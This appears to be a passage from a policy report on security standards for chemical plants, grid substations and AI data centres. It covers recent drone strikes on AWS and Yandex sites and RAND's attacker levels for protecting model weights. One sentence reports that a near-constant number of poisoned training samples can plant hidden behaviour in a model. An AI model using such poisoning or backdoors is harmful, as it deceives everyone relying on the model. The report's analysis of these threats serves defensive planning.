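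CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that the agency can no longer require companies to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out their security plans. CISA encourages companies to keep their defences and offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reported that the vetting of staff for terrorist links had stopped too. Unlike physical defences such as fences, this vetting depends on a federal programme, because companies cannot check employees against the government's terrorist watchlist themselves.

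In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray), CISA's head of chemical security noted four months later that the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security for the first time in 15 years. The lapse continued in September 2025, when CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* carried the same notice. Many plants have presumably kept the equipment they had bought. They are more likely to save money on guards, training and repairs, and without inspections or reports the government has no reliable way to find out how much they have cut.

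### Substations

On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took weeks. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the high-voltage grid, ordered a physical security standard in March 2014. It approved the first version, CIP-014-1, that November in *Order No. 802* (2014), and the standard took effect in 2015.

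The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, drafts these standards. Grid companies and other interested parties vote on them before NERC's board and FERC decide whether to approve them. The Nuclear Energy Institute could lobby the NRC over the reactor DBT, but its members had no vote on it.

CIP-014 first requires a company to identify which of its substations matter to the wider grid. Every substation operating at 500 kilovolts or more needs an assessment. A lower-voltage substation needs one if it connects to at least three other substations and its lines have a combined score above 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300. For example, a substation with two 345-kilovolt lines and one 230-kilovolt line, each to a different substation, would score 3,300 and need an assessment.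 If all three lines were 230 kilovolts, it would score 2,100 and would not need one.

The owner then studies what would happen if attackers disabled the substation. It counts as critical only if its loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation (the grid breaking into pieces) or cascading failures, so a blackout limited to one county would not qualify. In effect, the owner is looking for target sets made up of a single substation, where the harm to prevent is the collapse of a large part of the grid.

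The owner of a critical substation also decides what kind of attacker to plan for. It must evaluate the threat, considering the site's features, past attacks on similar sites, and any intelligence or warnings it has received, and then write a security plan. An outside party verifies the list of critical sites, and an unaffiliated reviewer examines the threat evaluation and the plan. The owner can reject the reviewer's advice if it records why. FERC considered letting government authorities add substations to an owner's list or remove them, but dropped the idea in 2014.

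This arrangement uses owners' knowledge of their equipment and surroundings. But an owner who assumes a weaker attacker can adopt a cheaper plan, and the reviewer can object to that assumption but cannot overrule it. Canada's nuclear operators also assess threats themselves, but the most sensitive sites have a national design-basis threat in addition to their own assessments.

### Moore County and the review

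On 3 December 2022, gunfire disabled two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2023), told FERC that five undamaged substations also had to shut down and that about 42,000 customers lost power during a cold spell. Utility Dive reported about 45,000. In November, attackers had hit six substations in Oregon and Washington State, and more damage in Washington followed at Christmas. In February 2023, the authorities stopped a plot against five substations around Baltimore.

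The rate at which such attacks were increasing is harder to establish. Robb counted almost 1,700 physical security incidents in reports to NERC's information-sharing centre for 2022, 10.5 per cent more than the year before. ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2023), a presentation by a regional grid body, gives just over 160 for the same year, from reports to the Department of Energy. The larger figure includes much vandalism and tampering, and most of those incidents did not affect the power supply. An owner could not work out from either figure how many armed people to prepare for.

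Twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC ordered NERC to review the standard. NERC answered in April 2023:

- **Coverage.** NERC saw no need to assess more substations. The standard already took in all those at 500 kilovolts and most at 345, and NERC's analysis did not suggest that losing any others would cause the failures it was meant to prevent.
- **Risk assessments.** Companies identified critical sites in inconsistent ways, and some could not produce adequate technical studies. NERC blamed vague wording in the standard and promised to revise it.
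- **Minimum protection.** NERC did not recommend a common minimum for all substations.

Robb argued against a common minimum largely because of cost. Cameras alone could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and utilities had reported spending $10 million to $15 million on substation security. A utility can also limit the harm by keeping spare transformers or bringing in mobile equipment, so the same attack may cause a long blackout in one place and a short one in another. This is a good argument, because spare parts can restore the power supply but nothing comparable can undo a radiation release or recover a stolen bomb.

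According to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), a commentary by the consultant Ampyx Cyber, NERC also argued that a fixed baseline would not take account of a design-basis threat process and would fail against a more sophisticated attack. This argument is less convincing, because a minimum that would not stop skilled attackers might still stop careless ones, and the standard does not require owners of other substations to go through any threat process.

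The Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), a campaign group, asked FERC to widen the standard by using regional grid operators' planning and operations models to determine which substations it covers. Five utility associations, filing as the Joint Trade Associations (2023), replied that the petition did not meet the basic requirements for such a request. FERC and NERC held a public conference on the standard in August 2023, but the revision that followed dealt only with the risk assessments.

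### The revision of 2026

FERC approved the new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026. Companies must now document their method and use both steady-state and dynamic studies, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. A steady-state study calculates the power flows once the grid has settled after losing a substation. A dynamic study covers the seconds after the loss, when generators can fall out of step, so it can reveal a collapse that a steady-state study would miss.

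Companies must also consider whether attackers could damage a neighbouring facility (within 1,500 feet, according to Ampyx Cyber) at the same time. This is a useful correction, because two substations may form a target set together even if losing either one alone would be harmless. The requirement still doesn't cover attackers who hit several distant substations on the same day, as the Baltimore plotters apparently hoped to do.

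FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) also mentions tighter deadlines for assessments. The rules on evaluating threats, writing security plans and getting outside reviews stay essentially the same, so the owner still chooses which attacker to assume. The standard takes effect on 1 October 2028, almost six years after the shootings in Moore County.

It would probably not have helped in Moore County. The attack caused a local blackout but did not destabilise the wider grid, and CIP-014-4 still sets no minimum protection for substations whose loss would have only local effects. That limit is defensible, because FERC and NERC are responsible for the stability of the whole grid, and a utility can ask its rate regulators to let it charge customers for more local protection. But the stability of the wider grid does little for people who lose their heating in December. After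 the 1993 events, the NRC added a capability to its assumed attacker, whereas the grid's regulators responded to Moore County by improving how critical sites are identified.

The grid rules will soon cover data centres too, but for a different reason. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for them because sudden changes in their power demand can disturb the grid, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational* (2026).

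### The three methods beside the reactor DBT

| | Power reactors | Federal buildings | Chemical plants (until July 2023) | Substations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the attacker | the NRC, in one DBT for sabotage at all plants | the ISC, in a catalogue of 33 events; tenants adjust for local threats | DHS, as standard types of attack | the owner, for each critical site |
| What triggers coverage | a reactor licence | nonmilitary use by federal employees | set amounts of listed chemicals, then a high-risk rating | voltage and connections, then a study showing a danger to the wider grid |
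| What the site must do | protect against the DBT | match protection to risk | meet 18 performance standards, more strictly in higher tiers | carry out a plan against the threats the owner identified |
| Who checks | NRC inspectors, partly through mock attacks | mainly the agencies themselves, using the ISC's benchmarks | DHS inspectors | outside reviewers, and auditors who enforce the standard |
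| Who pays | the plant owner | the agencies in the building | the company | the owner, who may recover the cost from customers |
| What evaluations found | guards win most exercises; GAO saw signs of industry influence on the DBT | GAO praised the method, but most agencies it examined did not fully follow it | GAO found slow reviews and gaps in the tiering; DHS counted almost 60 per cent more security measures | NERC found inconsistent risk assessments |
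| Latest position | the NRC is reviewing the DBT and the security rules | the 2024 edition applies | authority expired in July 2023 and was still lapsed in September 2025 | CIP-014-4 takes effect in October 2028 |

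## What an attack on a large computing facility could do

An AI data centre is a building or campus where companies train and run AI models on tens of thousands or more specialised processors. No security standard exists specifically for these sites, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that owners largely set their own security requirements, and that some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry think companies may need to move closer to the security of nuclear plants. Whether they should depends on what harm the guards would prevent. Guards at a nuclear power plant mainly prevent a release of radiation, but an attack on a computing campus could cause at least four kinds of harm, and a defence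 against one may not protect against the others.

### Four harms

| Harm | Who suffers | How fast | Can anyone undo it? | Do backups help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or designs | the developer, and anyone against whom the thief uses the model | possibly months after the copying | no | no |
| Secret tampering with hardware or models | everyone who relies on the model | possibly long after the tampering | yes, once somebody finds it | only copies older than the tampering |
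| Destruction or long outage | the owner, its customers and their customers | within minutes | mostly, but new equipment can take months and unsaved data is gone | yes, if the attackers can't reach them too |
| Seizure of control | whoever the intruders turn the machines against | minutes to days | the operator can switch the machines off, but not reverse what they have already done | only for a clean restart |

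**Theft.** Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. IAPS describes the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Weights are easier to protect than a design or training method, which an employee can memorise and take to another company. They fill a terabyte or more, which is too much to memorise and difficult to move unnoticed.

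A limit on outgoing network traffic delays thieves, as a thick wall does. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the site lets out no more than 100 megabits a second (both figures are invented), copying them over the network takes about 44 hours, so staff who notice on the first day can still cut the connection before the copy is complete. Once a full copy is outside, the Department of Energy's strategy of surrounding the thieves and retaking the material has no equivalent, because the thieves can make more copies.

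Attackers can tamper with chips, cables, or cooling and power equipment before the supplier delivers them. They can also corrupt a model's training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research that found the number of corrupted samples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so a larger set is no protection in itself. An operator who finds a doctored cooling controller can replace it, but hidden behaviour in a model is harder to find and is also present in every backup made since the tampering.

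Intruders who seized control of the software that assigns work to the processors could run their own programs or misuse the models on the site. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, describes how they could also harm people outside the site by switching workloads on and off. This could make one site's power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the connected grid. Armed people who only occupied the building would gain much less, since the operator or the utility could cut the power. Guards can help mainly by keeping intruders and disloyal employees away from the control systems.

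### How the hazard differs from a reactor's

An attack on a data centre could endanger people nearby much as an industrial fire does, and could force them from their homes, but it could not release radiation. Protecting the surrounding population is the main reason for guarding a reactor, but it would be a minor reason for guarding most computing sites.

A nuclear plant's operators would quickly know that the core was melting, and a theft of plutonium leaves less in the store. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may learn of the theft only when somebody else uses the model, or may never learn of it.

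A computing failure affects anyone who depends on the service, however far away they are, whereas radiation weakens with distance. Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian company Yandex's data centres in October 2026 disrupted Russian Railways, a mobile operator, banking apps, shop chains, and businesses in neighbouring countries, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Few people know these dependencies in advance. CISA had wanted to trace how a data centre failure might spread to sectors such as healthcare, but Bloomberg Government reported in April that a partial government shutdown had halted the work.

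The hazard of a computing site can also change suddenly, because the harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do. A campus might hold a mediocre model in spring and a much more dangerous one in autumn, behind the same fences and guards. A graded approach would have to grade the site again each time. By contrast, engineers can calculate a reactor's worst release from its fuel and the strength of its containment, and the answer stays much the same for years. The NRC can also propose a limit of 25 rem for reactors, but regulators have no unit for the harm from a stolen model and no equivalent limit.

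### How bad a theft or sabotage would be

People disagree about how serious the theft of a frontier model would be. IAPS considers it a serious danger to national security and Western technological leadership, and thinks adversaries could easily use stolen weights. It also expects companies to spend too little on preventing theft, because part of the harm would fall on their country and on other firms. Regulation of reactors and chemical plants is usually justified in the same way, although the people at risk from model theft are not the facility's neighbors.

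There are good reasons to think the loss from a stolen model would be smaller. The model would fall behind as its developer builds better ones. To run it for millions of users, the thief would need the same scarce processors that the developer needs. Some developers also publish the weights of capable models, so the thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one.

Those points are strongest if the loss is commercial, and weaker if the model could help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. A small group might need it for only a few such tasks and would not have to serve millions of users. The thief could also remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer could neither monitor the model's use nor withdraw it. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on what the model could do without its safeguards and how far ahead it is of free models, both of which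 can change with each new release.

How serious sabotage would be is just as uncertain. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after a power cut they can usually go back to the latest copy and lose some hours of work. Bloomberg Government's claim that even the slightest disruption at an AI data centre can have long-term consequences for training therefore seems too strong as a general rule. Losing the processors, or discovering that the saved copies are corrupt, would be much worse than a power cut.

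The American Security Project worries more about the effects on people who use the models. It counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose results are the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. In these uses, a wrong answer from a secretly altered model might do more damage than an outage, because officials can see an outage and go back to older methods.

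Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have tried to model how attacks would reduce a country's strength in AI. Their model traces the effects of losing processors, electricity, water, data or skilled staff. It has no numerical simulation yet, and some of its inputs are assumptions, such as the number of frontier models it takes to reach a new generation of capability. People can use it to think of targets, but not to estimate how much a given attack would reduce a country's strength in AI.

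### Power, water and processors

The same researchers gathered estimates for eleven frontier AI data centres in the United States and China. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic share, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, roughly three quarters of the output of a large reactor. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. The Yandex site in Vladimir, one of the sites the Ukrainian drones hit, is far smaller at 40 to 50 megawatts.

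The eleven campuses are only a selection. If there are a few dozen in total, a regulator could still examine each site's security plan, as the NRC does for reactors. Ordinary data centres are far more numerous, and many of the dependent services run in them.

A single campus can cost tens of billions of dollars. Iran has threatened one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), called Stargate, which Help Net Security values at $30 billion. Reactor owners spent about $18 million a site on security improvements in the three years after September 2001, less than a thousandth of that price. The cost of guards is therefore a weaker objection at a large computing campus than it was at most reactors, chemical plants or substations, though guards may not be what such a site needs most.

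Attackers can disable a data centre without touching its servers by damaging its power distribution or cooling, as Mint's *Decoded* points out. A rack of AI processors uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts it needs liquid cooling. Large sites use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project, much of it from small local utilities with few IT staff.

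Some of the equipment that supplies a data centre's power is off-site and belongs to someone else. The American grid standard may not cover a substation that mainly feeds a data centre, because losing it might cause only a local problem. Some companies have responded by building their own substations. In reactor security terms, a target set is the equipment an attacker would have to disable to cause a particular harm. For an outage, it might consist of an off-site substation and the site's backup generators, and the site's guards could protect only the generators.

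How long the harm lasts depends on what the attackers break. Utilities can often restore a damaged power line within days, but replacements for destroyed processors have to come from manufacturers that already have customers waiting. Moving the work elsewhere is hard because demand for AI computing exceeds supply and few companies keep a spare campus. A complete duplicate of the power, cooling and processors would solve the problem but roughly double the price.

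### The plot in Virginia

The clearest American case is a plot by one man, Seth Aaron Pendley of Wichita Falls, Texas. In January 2021 he told a confidential source that he planned to blow up an Amazon data centre, and he chose one in Virginia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believed that the FBI, the CIA and other agencies used the servers. He wanted to provoke a reaction from "the oligarchy" that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship.

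Pendley drew a map and planned to disguise his car. He had no explosives, so the source introduced him to a supplier who was really an FBI employee. The FBI arrested him on 8 April after he loaded harmless devices into the car. A judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The attacker profile in this case is one person with a car, firearms and no known helper on the staff. His estimate of the damage was almost certainly too high, since no single building carries anything like 70 per cent of the internet. But an attacker who misjudges the consequences may still pick the target, so a regulator can't rule out an attack just because it would achieve little. The case also fits the old assumption that the authorities will hear of a plot in time, but only because he talked about it.

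### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a drone strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. AWS, which rents out computing to other companies, is the world's largest cloud provider. Uptime Institute analysts called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

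The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight fires damaged more equipment. AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of data centres that can take over from one another if one fails. The UAE region had three, and the standard recovery plans did not work when two failed at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Some banks had trouble operating.

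SMEX, a digital rights group, reports further Iranian attacks on AWS sites in Bahrain in March and April. The loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the damage went beyond what its services "are designed to withstand".

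Most customers in Bahrain had moved before April because AWS had urged them to after the first strike. Their data survived because they had copies in other regions, not because anyone had defended the buildings. A copy in another country probably protects against this kind of harm better than any physical defence of the site.

Iran's motive is less clear than the damage. Its Fars News Agency claimed that the attack on the Bahrain site was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has established whether the strikes affected military computing, according to Fortune (2026). Just Security found no public information that any armed force used these particular buildings. An operator that accepts military customers may therefore make all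 its sites more attractive targets, including those that do no military work.

### Ukraine and Russia

By autumn both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine were hitting data centres. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article by Chris Stokel-Walker. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

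Ukrainian drones then hit three of Yandex's six data centres: Sasovo on the night of 7 October, Kaluga on the 9th and Vladimir on the night of the 11th. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped working and were still down on 12 October, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Sasovo houses two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex develops its AI models. The Sasovo strike is therefore the closest yet to an attack on a frontier AI site, although Yandex's machines are small and old by American standards.

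It now seems much more likely that Ukraine aimed at the Sasovo data centre than at the machine-tool plant whose grounds it stands in. The target was uncertain at first because the plant supplies the Russian defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* noted that the plant might have been the target. But Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, then described the strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, and two more Yandex sites burned within days.

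Outage monitors showed no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services after the first strike, but more than 80 services were disrupted after the third. The region in Bahrain also kept working after losing one zone, but not after losing two. Backup sites work well against an accident or a lone bomber, but less well against an attacker who can return to attack them. Security rules that assess one site at a time would not account for the risk of repeated attacks across several sites.

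Replacing the equipment may be harder than repairing the buildings. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that Oleg Shakirov, who studies cyber policy, expects a difficult recovery because Russia has to import most of the equipment despite sanctions and high worldwide demand. He also cautions that outsiders don't know the real extent of the damage.

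People have already exaggerated the effects of the strikes. Politicians, including Zelensky, suggested that Russian propaganda accounts had gone quieter as a result, and a chart of falling "bot" traffic from Yandex spread online. The journalist Ilya Lozovsky replied that such traffic consists of things like search engine requests, not fake social media accounts. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes affected disinformation.

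### Who the likely attackers are

States at war caused nearly all the confirmed physical damage in these cases by attacking from the air. On the night of the Vladimir strike, Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions. No company's guards could stop an attack like that. Under the NRC's rules, such attackers are either enemies of the state or beyond the DBT, and the government has to stop them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, expects the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in future wars.

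There is much less evidence from inside the United States. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data centre, but that attack targeted a person, not a site. The American Security Project thinks that Americans are more likely than foreign agents to attack a data centre on American soil. It also claims that protesters have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but it names no incident, so a regulator should confirm this before adding it to a threat assessment. According to industry surveys in its report, insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders. The surveys cover all kinds of breach at all kinds of data centre, and do not measure how many employees would help an armed attack or copy a model.

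None of the incidents here is a confirmed physical theft of weights. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because a successful thief would avoid attention and a company may prefer not to report a theft. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it had judged that the intruder was acting alone.

Attacks on other infrastructure, which the IAEA also wants analysts to study, provide better evidence of attackers' patience and skill. In February 2024 the US government reported with high confidence that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The aim was to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan, not to steal AI models. But data centres depend on the same utilities, and hackers who can stay hidden that long would be well suited to theft or tampering.

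Backup copies abroad protected most of the customers in Kyiv and Bahrain, but backups would not help a developer whose model weights had been stolen. A regulator who only counted incidents would miss this difference, and would prepare for drones while doing little about theft.

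## Attacker levels already proposed for AI computing

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND proposed a scale for ranking the attackers AI developers might face, and much of the later work on securing AI data centres borrows its terms. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe how well a developer has to protect a model against them. The scale comes from computer security and ranks operations by their resources, whereas a DBT lists what attackers can bring to the site.

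### Five levels of attacker

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited security expertise | several days | $1,000 | nothing | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | their own hacking tools | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major hacking infrastructure | criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
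| OC3, insiders | no number given | not given | much less than the ten professionals | access to sensitive resources | a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and a state's legal cover | many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | access that a state has built up over decades | the few operations that the most capable states care about most |

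The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attackers already own. An OC4 operation has $100,000 for each of its 100 people, which would leave little for equipment if it also had to cover their salaries for the year. RAND points out that a state can reuse its hacking tools for much less than they cost to develop.

RAND's definitions offer less certain protection at the highest security level. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Reactor guards, by contrast, have had to hold off the attackers in their DBT with "high assurance". Repeated attempts also matter, because the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a developer had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each operation (an invented figure) and faced ten independent ones, there would be about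 a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

### How RAND derived the levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government specialists in information security, two were experts on insider threats, and the rest came from the security industry or were independent AI experts. None of RAND's categories is for specialists in guarding buildings, although some interviewees may have known the subject.

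The researchers listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. They included a method if they found real cases of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. The experts then scored how likely one operation at each level was to succeed with each method, from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic defences, and considered whether the attackers would be willing to take the risk.

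A defence against an attack method belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Bribery, for example, scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences using the experts' advice. The scores are rough averages, and opinions varied widely on spies, physical access and what states can do.

The NRC's staff also looked mainly for methods that attackers had already used. RAND was more willing to go beyond the public record, because many national security experts told it that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. This makes RAND's list more complete, but outsiders cannot check the secret cases.

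### Break-ins and insiders

Seven of the 38 methods involve physical access, and another five involve influencing people or the organisation. These are some of the scores:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching sensitive equipment in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras or alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
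| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An armed break-in scores 1 at OC3, although that level includes well-resourced terrorists. By RAND's rule, defences against armed intruders can therefore wait until SL4. Yet RAND's example is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where intruders overpowered the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The guard is in the same danger whatever the robbers want, though RAND could fairly answer that the scores measure progress towards stealing weights, and that a robber who takes a server may not be able to read what is on it.

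Guarding increases from level to level. At SL2, guards admit only authorised people and log visitors. At SL3, the data centre is guarded or locked at all times, staff search it for intruders and hidden devices, and testers try to get in. SL4 requires more guarding than SL3 and bans devices near the equipment. SL5 requires supervision for everyone who enters and significantly more guarding than SL4. RAND's overview gives these increases in relative terms, so a site manager can't use it to work out how many guards to hire.

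RAND's SL2 does not protect against insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 up, a developer has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, run an insider threat programme, and make staff use software that limits copying. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

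A recruiter can also lie about whom they work for. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help a foreign agency, believing this will slow AI down. Screening staff for sympathy with a hostile country would miss that employee. The NRC's principle that a DBT should ignore who sponsors an attacker seems just as useful here.

### From weights to whole data centres

In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, because developers would need equipment that did not exist and probably help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

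The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is trying to make SL5, the highest level, achievable. In May 2025, it had about 40 members. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* that month that it aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. It now has more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

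The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls that supplement a general catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. This first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about future models, because a company can postpone some of the daily restrictions but can't easily rebuild a finished campus. The IAEA gives similar advice about new nuclear facilities.

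Physical protection also supports computer security. Some AI chips can shield a model's weights while running it, but the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* notes that commercial designs are not intended to stop physical attacks. Walls and guards have to protect against those attacks instead.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report. It argues that developers could build SL5 sites today with proven technology, by dividing the computers into strictly separate parts and using one-way data links. But these sites would only run trained models, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. It is less clear whether a campus that trains models or serves millions of customers could meet the same standard.

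The American government could also play a larger role. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level. IFP, the think tank that published the essay, separately recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A trial would be valuable because RAND's levels are based mostly on expert opinion, and nobody has published a test of a complete SL5 site.

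In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to the ideas behind a model. They kept the five attacker levels but defined separate security levels for training methods and designs. They listed 44 ways of obtaining these, and their experts rated human spying and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Guards at a data centre can do little to stop a researcher from revealing ideas in conversations outside work. A developer might therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

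### Government guidance

IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 experts for its paper on data centre security and concluded that the sites now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. It asked governments to develop a security standard in phases, beginning with current good practice and working up to defence against state attackers. It suggested that NIST write the standard for the United States.

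NIST has since released a first public draft of an analysis of threats and security gaps, with basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) listed talks on the SL5 supplement, a "RAND SL3 Standard" and a government framework for a data centre standard. RAND's levels may therefore influence the official American guidance, which is still in draft.

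The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting a proven security standard until an AI-specific one is ready. It finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking electronic signals, except at classified sites. Attackers can use these signals to work out secrets such as encryption keys, sometimes without touching the equipment.

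Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) distinguishes between kinds of attack instead of ranking attackers by their resources. For forcible attacks, such as robbery or terrorism, NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends deterring attackers, detecting them early and delaying them until help arrives. For covert attacks, such as espionage, it recommends putting barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to whatever needs protecting, which also helps against insiders.

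NPSA puts detection before delay in the covert case because spies measure success differently than overt attackers do. That order suits passwords better than model weights. A spy who copies a password gains little if the owner notices and changes it, but a thief with a full copy of a model's weights can use it even after the developer finds out. A computing site therefore needs to delay covert copying as well. RAND's SL4 does this with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure, which some thought very useful and others thought ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

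NPSA gives practical advice on ventilation, cable chambers and building controls, but does not tell owners how strong an attacker to plan for. A company that runs its own data centre decides this from its own risk assessment. Commercial operators should meet their customers' expectations and give customers the security details in confidence when customers invite bids. Customers can probably judge the risk to their own data fairly well, but they have less reason to pay for preventing harm to other people.

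AI companies can also name the attackers they plan for in their safety policies. RAND cited two such policies from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which match safety requirements to what a model can do. RAND noted that the levels in these policies often depend on which attackers the company should keep out, but that the companies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. It proposed its own levels partly to fill that gap. The levels also make companies' commitments easier to compare, since two companies could both promise to stop "state attackers" when one meant OC4 and the other OC5.

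### What a guard force would still need to know

A developer protecting a campus against OC4 would be planning for an operation of 100 people. Perhaps 99 of them work at computers abroad and one applies for a job as a cleaner, or a dozen might arrive with rifles. RAND's definition includes experts in physical operations but does not mention weapons, tools, vehicles or willingness to die. An engineer cannot calculate how long a wall will delay these attackers without knowing what they would use on it. Two developers could assume very different tools and both claim to have reached SL4. Owners of critical substations have much the same freedom to choose what they assume about attackers.

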